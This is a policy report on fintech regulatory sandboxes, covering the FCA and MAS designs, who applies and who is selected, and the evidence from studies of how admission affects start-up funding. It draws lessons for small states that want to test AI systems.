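# What Fintech Regulatory Sandboxes Teach Small States About Testing AI

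## What a regulatory sandbox is and how the idea reached AI

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a regulator supervises selected firms while they test new products, often with some rules relaxed. Financial regulators have run such programmes since 2016, mostly for fintech, meaning new technology in payments, lending, insurance and investment. Governments are now building similar programmes for artificial intelligence, including some small states, which have little leverage over the companies that make AI systems and few people able to examine those systems. Do these programmes show whether products are safe, or do they mainly attract industry? How much of what a developer tells a small state about its system can the state check for itself? This report looks first at the record in finance, where sandboxes have a ten-year head start.

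### From British fintech to ninety AI sandboxes

The name and basic design of the regulatory sandbox come from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. In November 2015 the FCA proposed to the Treasury a "safe space" for trying out products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". At the time, a start-up had to pay for a licence before it could find out whether anybody wanted its product, and established firms feared that the regulator would later punish them for experimenting. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) estimated that regulatory uncertainty could lengthen the time to market by about a third and cut a firm's valuation by about 15%. Those estimates came from studies of medical technology and drug companies, so for finance they were little better than guesses.

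The FCA opened its sandbox to applications in June 2016. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already started a forerunner, Project Catalyst, in 2012 to encourage consumer-friendly innovation, but other regulators copied the British version. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, including some that governments had announced but not yet opened. About 70% were in emerging and developing economies. The World Bank also found that some authorities set up sandboxes partly to emulate their peers.

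These programmes tested algorithms from the start. In the FCA's first year, several firms tested robo-advice (automated financial advice), usually with a qualified adviser checking the output before a customer could act on it. In 2019 the Danish financial regulator drew on its own sandbox to write recommendations on machine learning for financial institutions, as Ahern (2021) notes in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers*. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, went further by obliging every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, traces this requirement to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act.

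By July 2026 the Datasphere Initiative, an organisation that maps such programmes, had found 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, out of 263 sandboxes of all kinds in 93 countries. Part of the increase from the World Bank's count of 73 comes from a broader use of the word "sandbox". The World Bank counted only fintech programmes. The definition in the Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) covers any "controlled learning environment" where people test AI systems or ways of governing them under set conditions, and it requires neither a regulator nor a relaxed rule.

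### Application, selection, testing, exit

The FCA has changed details since 2016, but a firm still goes through the same four steps.

To apply to the sandbox, a firm fills in a form and drafts a testing plan. The FCA asks for a hypothesis, something to compare the results with, the number and type of customers, the main risks, and an exit plan for ending the test early without harming customers. By reading the application, the regulator gets a fairly full picture of a product before it reaches the market.

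The FCA selects firms for its sandbox on five criteria: the product belongs to UK financial services, it is genuinely new, consumers stand to benefit, the firm needs the sandbox in order to test, and it is ready to do so. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a first review takes two to three weeks, and firms that fail it get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. A panel of senior staff then decides on the rest, with a target of 8 to 12 weeks. Successful firms get a named case officer. Acceptance is not officially an endorsement, and asking for one counts against an applicant. The regulator can choose what to observe, but only from among the firms that apply.

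*Testing.* The firm and its case officer spend about four weeks preparing. A firm that needs a licence must apply for one separately, and it covers only the test. The test normally lasts around six months and involves a small number of customers. In 2015 the FCA considered requiring informed consent from every customer, as in a clinical trial, but noted that cautious people would opt out and distort the results. It preferred to settle protections case by case. For example, one early firm promised people moving house that it would sell their old home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value interest-free, and the FCA made the firm hold extra capital against those promises. Testing shows the firm how real customers react and lets the regulator see a business model up close, though this takes staff time.

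Within three months of finishing, the firm submits an exit report on what it tested and what it found. The firm decides whether to launch, and if its licence was restricted, it must ask the FCA to lift the limits. About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort significantly changed their business model before launch, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). The FCA promises to keep proposals confidential and to share no information externally without the firm's consent unless the law compels it, so the public depends largely on the regulator's own summaries.

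### Relaxed rules, individual guidance and a live test

The FCA's current web page, *Regulatory Sandbox*, describes its programme as "not regulatory exempt". Many people think the rules do not apply in a sandbox because they confuse three ingredients that a regulator can offer separately.

One is regulatory relief: a waiver, a restricted licence or a promise not to enforce, lasting as long as the test. The FCA can waive or modify its own rules but not national or international law. Its "no enforcement action" letters cover only its own disciplinary powers, so a customer who loses money can still make a claim. In the first year, the tool it used most was the restricted licence, under which a firm still has to meet requirements, but in proportion to the size of its test.

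In individual guidance, the regulator explains how it interprets the rules for one firm's test. In the 2015 design, a firm that followed this guidance could be certain that the FCA would not act against it. The FCA also gives weaker "informal steers". A firm relies on these at its own risk, and the FCA reserves the right to change its mind.

A live test is a trial with real users or real transactions, within agreed limits on numbers, time and money.

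Other programmes combine these elements differently. In Australia, a firm that judges that it meets published criteria can notify the regulator and begin, so it gets relief and a live test without individual vetting. An innovation office, or advice desk, offers guidance but no test or relief. The mix affects what a regulator can learn, because only a live test can show how a product behaves when the people it is meant for use it. A regulator learns nothing about harm from a waiver alone, and may learn less than it would under ordinary supervision if the waived rule required the firm to report.

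### The programmer's sandbox and the lawyer's

Programmers first used the word "sandbox" for an isolated environment in which a developer can run suspicious code without endangering the rest of the machine or the network. A regulatory sandbox is almost the opposite, because its purpose is to let a product reach real customers. It limits the risk with a cap on customers, an end date and a compensation scheme.

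The FCA uses "sandbox" in both senses. In 2015 it suggested that industry build a "virtual sandbox" for trying products on shared data, and it now runs a Digital Sandbox, where firms build prototypes using data sets that the platform supplies. It has since added a Supercharged Sandbox with Nvidia computing power for AI tests, which drew 132 applications and supported 23 firms, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*. No real customers take part in these environments, so the tests can't harm customers or show how they would behave. A government that announces an "AI sandbox" may therefore be offering a technical test environment, a legal concession or both.

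### Three things called an AI sandbox

Even the programmes that governments run for policy reasons differ in their legal effects. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a 2025 survey by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, includes examples of all three main kinds.

Some AI sandboxes are waiver schemes. Utah's AI office can grant a company running a pilot up to two years of exemptions from state law, capped fines and time to fix violations. Others offer supervised help with compliance and leave the law as it stands. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, for example, advised the public employment service on a generative AI tool for jobseekers and recommended standard prompts that elicit as little personal data as possible. The sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires are closest to this kind. The third kind, the AI testing programme, has no legal effect. Singapore's Global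 AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025, matches companies' AI applications with specialist testers.

The Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026) sorts AI sandboxes differently, counting 46 regulatory ones, 15 operational ones (technical environments with data and computing power) and 13 hybrids. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* explains that regulatory sandboxes are those a regulator supervises, so the group includes both Utah's and France's. The count of 46 therefore does not show how many governments have relaxed a rule for AI.

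The three kinds differ in how useful they are to a small state. A waiver protects a company only inside the territory that grants it, so a firm with relief in Utah must still follow federal law, and California law if it operates there. The smaller the market, the less useful such relief is. Some states also have little to waive. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* (2025) includes Mauritius and Rwanda among its six cases and focuses on places that have no AI regulation yet, where a sandbox is a quick way to learn about the technology. Help with compliance also requires a law to comply with. A testing programme can run without a waiver or a statute, but it needs people who can do the testing.

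### What makes a state small

For the purpose of testing AI, a small state is a jurisdiction whose market developers can skip without much loss and whose regulators have few technical specialists. Population is a poor measure for this purpose. Market size determines whether developers will accept a regulator's demands. If a regulator in a large market requires test results before a launch, most companies will produce them, but they can respond to the same demand in a small market by launching elsewhere. Specialist staff determine how much the regulator learns from a test, because someone has to be able to tell a good test from a bad one and ask for data the company left out.

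The fintech record supports both halves of the definition. The World Bank reports that some regulators had to wind down their sandboxes because no applicants were ready to test, and it warns that a sandbox may be less suitable for a country with a thin market or an under-resourced regulator. The OECD finds that regulators often lack the technical expertise to supervise complex AI systems. A state can meet one half of the definition without the other. Singapore's home market is modest, but its infocommunications regulator owns a foundation that works on AI testing, so its results may not transfer to a state whose regulator has very few staff.

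### Safety knowledge or industry

Governments usually give two reasons for opening a sandbox, and the FCA gave both at the outset. It wanted to build consumer protections into new products, and it wanted Britain "to remain Europe's leading FinTech Hub". According to Ahern, the regulator expects to learn from watching firms closely, and the jurisdiction expects extra business because the sandbox marks it as friendly to fintech. These aims can be compatible, but they conflict over details such as how fast to decide on applications, because a quick decision pleases firms but leaves less time to examine them.

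Regulatory learning also differs from safety knowledge. Regulatory learning is anything a regulator finds out through a sandbox, including where its own rules are unclear. In February 2026 the FCA chose four of 20 applicants to test stablecoins, digital tokens that aim to hold a steady value. Financial IT's *FCA Selects 4 Firms To Test Stablecoin Innovation In Its Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) reports that one aim was to assess the FCA's proposed rules in a live environment, which is useful regulatory learning. But a regulator can learn a lot about its rules without gaining safety knowledge, which is narrower and covers how often, how badly and under what conditions a product causes harm.

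The FCA's first-year review of its sandbox describes a firm that used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the firm's price beat all the competitors the FCA checked. The FCA also found that volatile currency values and uncertain timing limited such tests, and it made many of these firms guarantee the money in transit. These details would help someone writing rules for money transfers, but the review doesn't say how often transfers failed or how much money was lost when they did. Its evidence of success is mostly commercial: around 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first cohort were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment. On safety, it reports that every test followed the standard safeguards, which describes procedure rather than results.

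A test of a savings product from the same period showed that better measurement was possible. Its customers saved significantly more than a comparable control group. A similar comparison for harm would count as evidence of safety knowledge if someone recorded how many people took part, what went wrong and how serious it was. The evidence would be stronger if the regulator stopped a product or changed a rule because of the result, or if outsiders could read the result and apply it to products that were never in the sandbox.

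Keeping a test small protects customers, but even a well-run small test can miss rare harms. If 300 customers use a product and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of customers). If a million people later use the product, as many as 10,000 could be harmed. In its application guide, the FCA acknowledges this trade-off by asking firms how many customers would give a meaningful result without exposing too many to risk.

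Showing that a sandbox attracts industry takes different evidence, such as firms moving to the jurisdiction or launching there first, and firms in the sandbox raising more money than similar firms outside it. None of this bears on safety by itself. Fundraising may be indirectly related to safety, though, because admission can attract investors by making a firm look sound, which is known as the certification effect. The FCA refuses to endorse products, yet its 2015 paper listed among the benefits of a restricted licence that even limited authorisation "can encourage investors". Those investors are relying on real knowledge if the regulator examined the firm properly, but only on the regulator's name if it did not.

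## Who applies and who gets in

A regulator can choose only among the firms that apply, so admission limits what a sandbox can later show. Even careful measurement during a test can't cover products whose makers didn't apply.

### What the FCA and MAS look for

The FCA publishes indicators for each of its five sandbox criteria. Under its *Regulatory sandbox eligibility criteria*, a firm shows that it needs the sandbox if it has no other way to reach the regulator, if its product doesn't easily fit the existing rules, or if full authorisation would cost too much for a short test. Having a dedicated supervisor or a large compliance team counts against it. Big banks normally have both, so this criterion favours newcomers.

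Under another version of the list, the FCA's *Sandbox eligibility criteria*, the regulator marks a product down on novelty if the market already has many like it, if the FCA's own experts find it unremarkable, or if it looks like "artificial product differentiation". It also marks down products that look designed to get around regulatory or tax obligations. The FCA now warns applicants off familiar business models such as "buy now, pay later" credit, peer-to-peer lending and money transfer, unless they can show a clear difference from what exists. To be ready, a firm needs the resources to run the test, adequate safeguards and a way to compensate customers.

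These criteria make sense for a programme that exposes real customers to new products, but they exclude much of what a regulator mainly interested in harm would want to study. Common products reach the most people, and products built to evade rules are probably among the most dangerous.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, opened a sandbox in 2016 with similar criteria. Applicants had to use new technology, or existing technology in a new way, and show a benefit to consumers or the industry. They had to define their test scenarios, safeguards and exit plan in advance. They also had to intend, and be able, to offer the service more widely in Singapore after the test.

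MAS has since added two variants. Sandbox Express, launched in 2019, gives applicants a decision within 21 days and uses conditions MAS wrote in advance. MAS limited it to insurance brokers, market operators and remittance firms, whose risks it considered low and well understood (Markets Media, *Singapore Launches Sandbox Express*). It can move complex applications to the original, slower sandbox (MAS, *Sandbox Express Guidelines*, 2020). MAS can decide quickly because it already understands most of the risk, so it has less to learn from the test.

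The third variant, Sandbox Plus, took effect in January 2022. MAS's *Monetary Authority of Singapore enhances FinTech Regulatory Sandbox* presented it as more effective one-stop help for firms. MAS opened eligibility to early adopters of a technology, not only the first firm to use it.

### Who applies in Britain

The FCA accepted one in three applications to its first seven cohorts, the batches in which it admitted firms before it let them apply at any time. The table uses figures the FCA (2026) released in response to a freedom-of-information request.

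| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 to 7 (2016 to 2021) | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The FCA may still be deciding on some recent applications, so the last row probably understates the final share. The figures also don't separate firms that failed on novelty from firms that failed on safeguards. That matters when judging safety, because a refusal for weak safeguards may have kept a dangerous product from customers, while lack of novelty has little bearing on risk. Screening also makes it harder to credit the sandbox with its firms' later success, since the FCA picked firms that already looked promising.

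About 70% of sandbox applications come from firms no more than two years old, according to the FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026). Across the sandbox and Innovation Pathways, the FCA's advice service, 92% of firms were using the services for the first time, and 64% of the proposals included a retail product. AI was the most common technology, at 37% of applications, up from 31% in 2025.

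These figures are a useful early sign of what start-ups are building, but they are a poor guide to how much AI British finance uses. They don't include a bank that deploys a credit model with help from its own lawyers and usual supervisor.

### Singapore's nineteen firms

MAS accepted 19 firms into Singapore's financial sandboxes between 2016 and 2025, according to its *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question* (2025). Fifteen graduated and obtained licences to operate as fully regulated firms, and one of those 15 has since ceased operations. The median application took about three months from submission to decision, including the time applicants spent answering MAS's questions.

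MAS had approved no firms for Sandbox Plus in nearly four years. It explained that most applications relied on technologies and solutions that already existed in Singapore. MAS had loosened the novelty requirement to attract more firms, but the applicants still didn't meet it.

MAS also turned some applicants away because existing rules already allowed their business, according to the reply. This had been common from the start. In 2017 the minister Ong Ye Kung said that MAS had received more than 30 applications, half of which had not needed the sandbox, OpenGov Asia reported. MAS told those firms to go ahead. Ong called this encouraging because it suggested that the ordinary rules left room for new ideas. It also suggests that many applicants mainly wanted an answer to a legal question, which an innovation office can give without running a test.

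The firms that did need the sandbox tended to have products that the rules had not anticipated. BondEvalue, for instance, used a distributed ledger, a database that several parties share, to sell bonds in smaller denominations than usual. According to *BondEvalue*, a profile by Singapore's Economic Development Board, no framework existed for the company when it began in 2016. It later tested its exchange through Sandbox Express. The board's job is to attract business to Singapore, so its profile is better evidence that the sandbox helps firms than that it finds problems.

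MAS sees many more firms when the law requires them to apply. Since 2020, companies that offer services in cryptocurrency and similar tokens have needed a licence. Fintech News Singapore reports that nearly 300 applied and MAS licensed 37. Most of the others were rejected or withdrew after concluding that they could not meet the requirements. Many of those firms would have had little reason to volunteer for a sandbox, but they had to show MAS their plans to get a licence.

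### How thin demand gets in a small market

Singapore's sandbox admitted nineteen firms in nine years, or about two a year. Relative to population, that is close to the British rate, since the FCA accepted 172 firms between 2016 and the end of 2023 in a country more than ten times as large. At the same rate, a state of 600,000 people would admit about one firm every five years, and perhaps fewer, because Singapore and Britain are both major financial centres. With so few cases, a regulator can't learn by comparing firms, and its staff may have forgotten how to run a test by the time the next firm arrives.

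Arizona, which opened the first US fintech sandbox in 2018, shows similar numbers. The state allows a two-year test and promises a decision within 90 days, but it excludes securities trading, insurance and services that only take deposits, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office, which runs the programme. Lenders in the sandbox must still follow certain legal limits on fees and interest. Early on, an official told Chamber Business News that having six participants meant "there's a level of innovation coming into the state". After more than three years, the office issued a press release that presented one graduate as proof of the programme's success. In both statements, officials measured the sandbox by the business it brought in.

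Some small markets do worse. The World Bank found that regulators in some of them had closed their sandboxes because too few firms were ready to test. Many governments have not opened a sandbox. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) counts only eleven fintech sandboxes among the thirty countries of the European Economic Area, which includes the EU. It treats opening one as a choice between policy instruments, since a government can also set up an advice desk or write an exemption into law. A country without a sandbox is therefore not necessarily hostile to new products.

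Small states could try to solve the problem by sharing applicants. The Global Financial Innovation Network, an international group of financial regulators, tried this with a joint programme for tests in several countries. According to Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the network opened applications in October 2020 and required each firm to meet the entry criteria of every jurisdiction where it wanted to test. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached a live test. The network has not run a second round. Pooling brought in a reasonable number of applicants, but the combined criteria removed nearly all of them. A shared sandbox for small states would probably need one set of criteria and one decision.

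### The firms that never enter

Allen, a law professor at American University who has criticised fintech sandboxes for years, argues that numbers are only part of the problem. Because sandboxes are voluntary, regulators learn nothing from them about two large groups of firms. One group has designed its products to comply with existing law and has no reason to apply. The other claims that the law doesn't cover it, and applying would weaken that claim. Regulators then choose among the remaining firms, often with few established criteria. Allen describes what they learn as "skewed from the start".

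The complaint about criteria doesn't fit the FCA very well, since it publishes its criteria and the signs it looks for. But a lot still depends on judgement, and whether something counts as "genuine innovation" is partly up to the FCA's own experts.

The argument about missing firms is stronger, and the records from Britain and Singapore support it, with a small qualification. In Singapore, half the early applicants turned out to be compliant already, so MAS did hear from some of these firms, but only those unsure whether they complied. MAS then let them launch without a test, so it learned something about its rules but nothing about how their products behaved.

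Regulators can't correct even roughly for this skew, because they don't know whether the entry criteria select for safer or riskier firms. Sandbox firms have agreed to supervision, and the regulator has checked their safeguards, so they may be safer than the rest of the market. They are also young, with few compliance staff and unproven products, which could make them riskier. A low rate of harm in a sandbox might mean that the whole market is safe, or just that the careful firms applied.

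### What a skewed sample can and can't answer

Some questions don't require a representative sample. One firm's test can show that a rule makes a useful product impossible, or reveal a new way for a product to fail. If a chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice about debt, the regulator knows that this can happen and can look for it in other chatbots. A test that finds no such failure is much weaker evidence, because the failure may be common among firms that didn't apply.

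A comparison inside a single test can also be sound. If a firm gives its product to a random half of its volunteers, the difference between the two halves shows how the product affected those people. The firm's reasons for joining the sandbox limit how far the result applies to other firms and customers, but they don't invalidate the comparison.

A small sandbox reveals little by itself about how common a harm is across a whole market. Suppose that sandbox firms serve 10% of a market's customers, and that the regulator knows for certain that 1% of those customers come to harm. If it knows nothing about the other 90%, the rate across the market could be anything from 0.1%, if nobody else comes to harm, to 90.1%, if everybody else does. The upper figure is unbelievable only because of evidence from outside the sandbox, such as complaints, inspections or legally required reports. Adding customers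 to the test would make the figure for the 10% more precise but would barely narrow the range for the market.

A sandbox is therefore better at finding possible problems than at measuring how common they are. To do both, a regulator needs a way to reach firms that didn't volunteer, as MAS had with its licensing rule.

### Which AI developers would apply to a small state

An AI start-up that sells a finished product to cautious buyers, such as a chatbot for hospitals or banks, has good reasons to apply. Its buyers need evidence, and a test supervised by a regulator could provide it. Firms with an unresolved legal question, for example about personal data, would benefit from guidance. So would foreign firms that plan to enter the market anyway and want a contact in government. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox is open to this kind of applicant.

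The developers of frontier models have much less reason to apply. They can reach users in a small state over the internet without a local launch, so they have little use for a local waiver. If they did apply, a state that copied the FCA's test of need would count their large legal teams against them. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download are even harder to bring in, because people in the state can run the models without any further decision by the developer.

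Allen's two missing groups may also be larger in AI than in finance. Finance has so many licensing rules that a new product often runs into one, while in a state with no AI law, nearly every AI product is already lawful. A binding law gives firms a reason to apply, but that may not be enough. Few developers can ignore the EU market, yet *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists attractiveness to providers as one of three main challenges for the EU's programmes, alongside capacity and coordination.

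The sandbox will therefore probably test applications, with start-ups answering questions about models that other companies built. A start-up can show how often its chatbot gives patients wrong answers, but it may know little about how the underlying model was trained or when the supplier will change it.

A small state can require tests of the AI systems its own public bodies plan to use, for example in benefits claims or school admissions, whether or not the suppliers would have volunteered. The sample would still leave out private uses of AI, but companies would not decide which of the state's own systems were tested.

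## Effects on investment and new firms

The most careful research on regulatory sandboxes examines whether participating firms raise more money. Commercial databases record when a start-up raised capital, how much and from whom, so investment is much easier to study than harm. But the FCA screened its applicants, so the firms it chose might have done well anyway. Two research teams studied the first five British cohorts with this problem in mind and reached different conclusions.

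### Money after admission

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, followed British fintech firms from the start of 2014 to mid-2019 using PitchBook, a database of investment deals. The FCA had admitted 118 firms by then. The researchers found 106 of them in the database and kept 56 after excluding those that belonged to large groups such as HSBC and those with missing details. They recorded whether each firm raised capital each quarter, and how much.

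Their main comparison relies on the gap of six to ten months between the FCA's cohorts. The researchers compared the change in first-cohort firms' fundraising after November 2016 with the change over the same months at firms that the FCA admitted later. The FCA eventually accepted every firm in this comparison, so the result can't come from differences between accepted and rejected firms. The method also removes the effects of a firm's permanent traits, such as a talented founder, and of any boom or slump that affected all firms at once.

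This comparison is valid only if early and late entrants would otherwise have followed the same path. The researchers found few differences between the cohorts in age, revenue or location, although firms in the last cohort were less often based in London. Early entrants also had not raised more money than the others in the year before they entered.

In a second comparison, the researchers matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender. In both comparisons, firms raised about 15% more capital after entry. The chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, or half, from an average of 6.1%. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), reported that entry also improved firms' survival and patenting.

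### What investors were reacting to

Cornelli and colleagues considered three explanations: admission might be good publicity, it might act as a stamp of approval (the certification effect), or the FCA's case officers might make it cheaper and less risky for a firm to comply with the rules.

They based much of their case for certification on timing. The estimated effect was 16% when they counted only the first two quarters after entry, 14% when they left those quarters out, and 4%, no longer statistically significant, when they left out the whole first year. This concentration in the first year suggests that admission itself gave investors new information, because the money would have arrived gradually if they had slowly discovered that these were good firms.

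Much of the extra money arrived before a firm could have finished its six-month test, so investors seem to have been responding to the FCA's decision to admit the firm rather than to evidence that its product worked safely.

The effect was about two-thirds smaller for firms at least five years old. After firms entered the sandbox, new investors became more common, and the share of investors from the United States rose by about 20 percentage points. Young firms are hard to judge and distant investors know less about them, so a regulator's approval should matter most in these cases. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less than half as much as the others, which suggests that the case officers' advice was also valuable.

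Publicity could still explain this evidence. Young firms are also the least known, so a press release would help them more than it would help an established company, as Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge. An American investor may have invested in a firm because the FCA vouched for it, or because the investor first saw its name on the FCA's list.

### How solid is the 15%?

The change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret than the 15% estimate. Most firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logs. Economists often do this, but it makes the estimate depend on the unit in which money is measured.

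Suppose firms raise $5 million at a time, in 6% of quarters before entry and 9% afterwards, so the average amount raised per quarter grows by half. The average of log(1 + amount) rises by 0.46 if amounts are measured in dollars, by 0.05 if in millions of dollars, and by 0.0015 if in hundreds of millions. Such results are usually read as percentages, so the same change would be reported as an increase of 46%, 5% or 0.15%.

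The working paper's summary statistics imply that amounts were measured in hundreds of millions of dollars before taking logs, since the largest amount is $387 million and the largest logged value is 1.583, the logarithm of 1 + 3.87. On that scale the 15% is not really a percentage, which also undermines the $700,000 that the researchers derived from it. Other ways of matching firms gave effects between 3% and 6%, which have the same units problem. The effect was positive and statistically significant under every matching method, so its direction is more certain than its size.

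The sample is also small. The 56 firms supplied 908 quarterly observations, and a firm raised money in only about 55 of them. Studies this small tend to overstate any significant effect they find.

The timing of entry could also explain the burst of funding. The FCA admits firms that are ready to test, and those firms are probably also looking for money. A firm that raises a round doesn't need another for a year or more, so funding would rise and fall in the same way even if no investor cared about the sandbox. The check on the year before entry helps, but it can't rule out a round that the firm had always planned to raise at launch.

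Papers that cite the result often omit these qualifications. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the 15% and 50% figures as evidence in a debate about AI rules. *The Role of Regulatory Sandboxes in FinTech Innovation* (2025) reports that Cornelli and colleagues studied over 500 sandbox firms and found them 15% more likely to secure funding, which misstates both the sample and the result.

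### Better from the start

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts but asked a different question. They wanted to separate screening, meaning that better firms end up in the sandbox, from momentum, meaning that firms improve once they are in. Their equation has a term for each:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{EverAdmitted}_i + \gamma\,\text{AfterEntry}_{i,t} + \tau Z_{i,t} + \delta_j + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

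*Y* is an outcome for firm *i* in period *t*, such as its number of employees or whether it raised money. EverAdmitted equals 1 for a sandbox firm in every period, including the years before it entered, and 0 for a comparison firm. Its coefficient, β, measures the constant difference between sandbox firms and similar outsiders. AfterEntry becomes 1 when a firm enters, so its coefficient, γ, measures any further change after entry. The other terms adjust for the firm's age, whether it is in London, its industry and the period, except the last, which is random error. If the sandbox makes firms better, γ should be positive. If it only gathers firms that were already better, β should be positive and γ close to zero.

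The researchers took sandbox firms that were no more than seven years old at entry. They paired each with one firm in the same industry that was founded in the same year, chosen at random from a database of high-growth start-ups. This gave 46 pairs with annual accounts and 38 pairs with fundraising data.

Sandbox firms were larger than the firms they were paired with, averaging 22 employees against 11. They also had higher liabilities, which may mean better access to credit or just more debt, but their assets were not significantly different. They were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise capital in a given quarter. None of these measures changed significantly after firms entered the sandbox. When the researchers compared sandbox firms only with one another, they found weak signs of staff growth but no significant rise in fundraising.

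The screening result is not very strong either. The 4.6-point gap in fundraising is statistically significant only when the equation leaves out AfterEntry, and neither term is significant when both are included.

Hellmann and colleagues count certification as part of screening, so they look for it in β, before entry. But investors can't respond to an admission that hasn't happened yet. If the FCA's approval brought in money, the increase should appear in γ, after entry. Their results are therefore evidence against both a large certification effect and the idea that the sandbox improves firms.

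### Why the two studies can disagree

The raw averages from Hellmann and colleagues show how much depends on the comparison.

| Group | Share of quarters in which a firm raised capital |
|---|---|
| Comparison firms | 12.8% |
| Sandbox firms, all quarters | 17.4% |
| Sandbox firms, before entry | 19.6% |
| Sandbox firms, after entry | 16.2% |

After entry, sandbox firms raised money in 16.2% of quarters, against 12.8% for the comparison firms. The sandbox can't have created this 3.4-point advantage, because the same firms had raised money even more often before they entered.

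The sandbox may have helped even though its firms' rate fell from 19.6% to 16.2%, because the comparison firms' rate may have fallen further over the same quarters. If the comparison rate fell from 17.0% to 10.5%, which would still average 12.8%, the sandbox firms did 3.1 points better than expected, matching the gain Cornelli and colleagues found. If it stayed at 12.8% throughout, the sandbox firms did 3.4 points worse than expected.

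After adjusting for industry and period, Hellmann and colleagues estimated a loss of 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. Their data are therefore consistent with a gain of three points. They are less consistent with a 50% increase, which would be nearly ten points for firms starting at 19.6%.

The samples also differ. Cornelli and colleagues counted quarters as far back as 2014, including many in which very young firms raised nothing. Hellmann and colleagues covered at most three years before and after entry, and their sandbox firms raised money nearly three times as often. Cornelli and colleagues also let the effect vary with a firm's age, location and chief executive's gender. Unless they first centred those characteristics on their averages, their headline estimate applies to a brand-new firm outside London run by a woman, not to a typical firm.

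The two sets of results are compatible if admission helped already promising young firms raise some money sooner but didn't make them better businesses. Neither study has enough firms to settle this. A regulator could have settled it by admitting eligible applicants at random and tracking the ones it turned away.

### Firms outside the sandbox

Hellmann and colleagues also looked at start-ups that never entered the sandbox. Across 23 industries, they compared the number of firms entering the sandbox each quarter with the number of new high-growth companies in the same industry. One more entrant was followed by roughly 9% more new companies two quarters later, and by about 4% more firms outside the sandbox raising money a year later. They found no significant relationship in the four quarters before entry, so they concluded that the sandbox helped these industries rather than attracting firms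 from ones already booming.

They suggest imitation as the reason. When one equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short tutorials and quizzes, later platforms knew that the FCA would probably accept the same arrangement. If that explanation is right, much of the benefit comes from clarifying the rules for everybody. A regulator can do some of that by publishing its interpretations, even without a live test.

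The evidence for this spillover is weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. They tested ten combinations of outcome and quarter from the time of entry onwards, and three were statistically significant, one of them only weakly. The industry categories are also broad. One is "computer programming activities", so a new company unrelated to finance could count as a beneficiary of the sandbox. The FCA may also be good at spotting fields that are about to grow, in which case some of the growth might have happened without the sandbox.

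The matched comparison by Cornelli and colleagues treats firms outside the sandbox as unaffected by it. If the spillover is real and outside firms in the same industry also gained, the comparison would understate the sandbox's effect.

### Evidence from other countries

Research outside Britain mostly compares whole countries. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) compared nine countries that had opened sandboxes, including Britain, Singapore and Australia, with nine that had not, including the United States, China and Germany. In the sandbox countries, total venture investment in fintech rose by 37.7% and the average investment by 86.4%, and both grew more than in the other countries. The number of investments did not rise significantly. Since the average grew much faster than the total, there must have been fewer deals in at least some countries.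 That looks more like large investments in existing firms than the creation of many new ones.

With nine countries in each group, one or two huge deals could change the result. Goo and Heo also counted some sandboxes as starting when they were announced, because investors watch for regulatory news, so part of the measured effect may have come before any firm began testing. They repeat a claim that British firms raised 6.6 times as much on average after leaving the sandbox. That figure has no comparison group, and start-ups that survive usually raise larger sums as they grow.

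*Funding for fintechs* (2021), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, covers a larger set of countries. It reports that, after adjusting for a country's level of development and other economic conditions, fintech investment as a share of GDP was about 75% higher in the years after a sandbox opened, and the number of deals per person was almost a quarter higher. Investment was also higher in countries with better regulation and, above all, more capacity for innovation.

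Most sandboxes admit only a few firms a year, so an effect of 75% would have to come mainly from firms outside the sandbox, which might take it as a sign that the government welcomes them. Or the sandbox may not be the cause, since governments may open sandboxes when their fintech industry is already growing quickly. Worldwide, the money that fintech firms raised grew by an average of 45% a year between 2010 and 2020.

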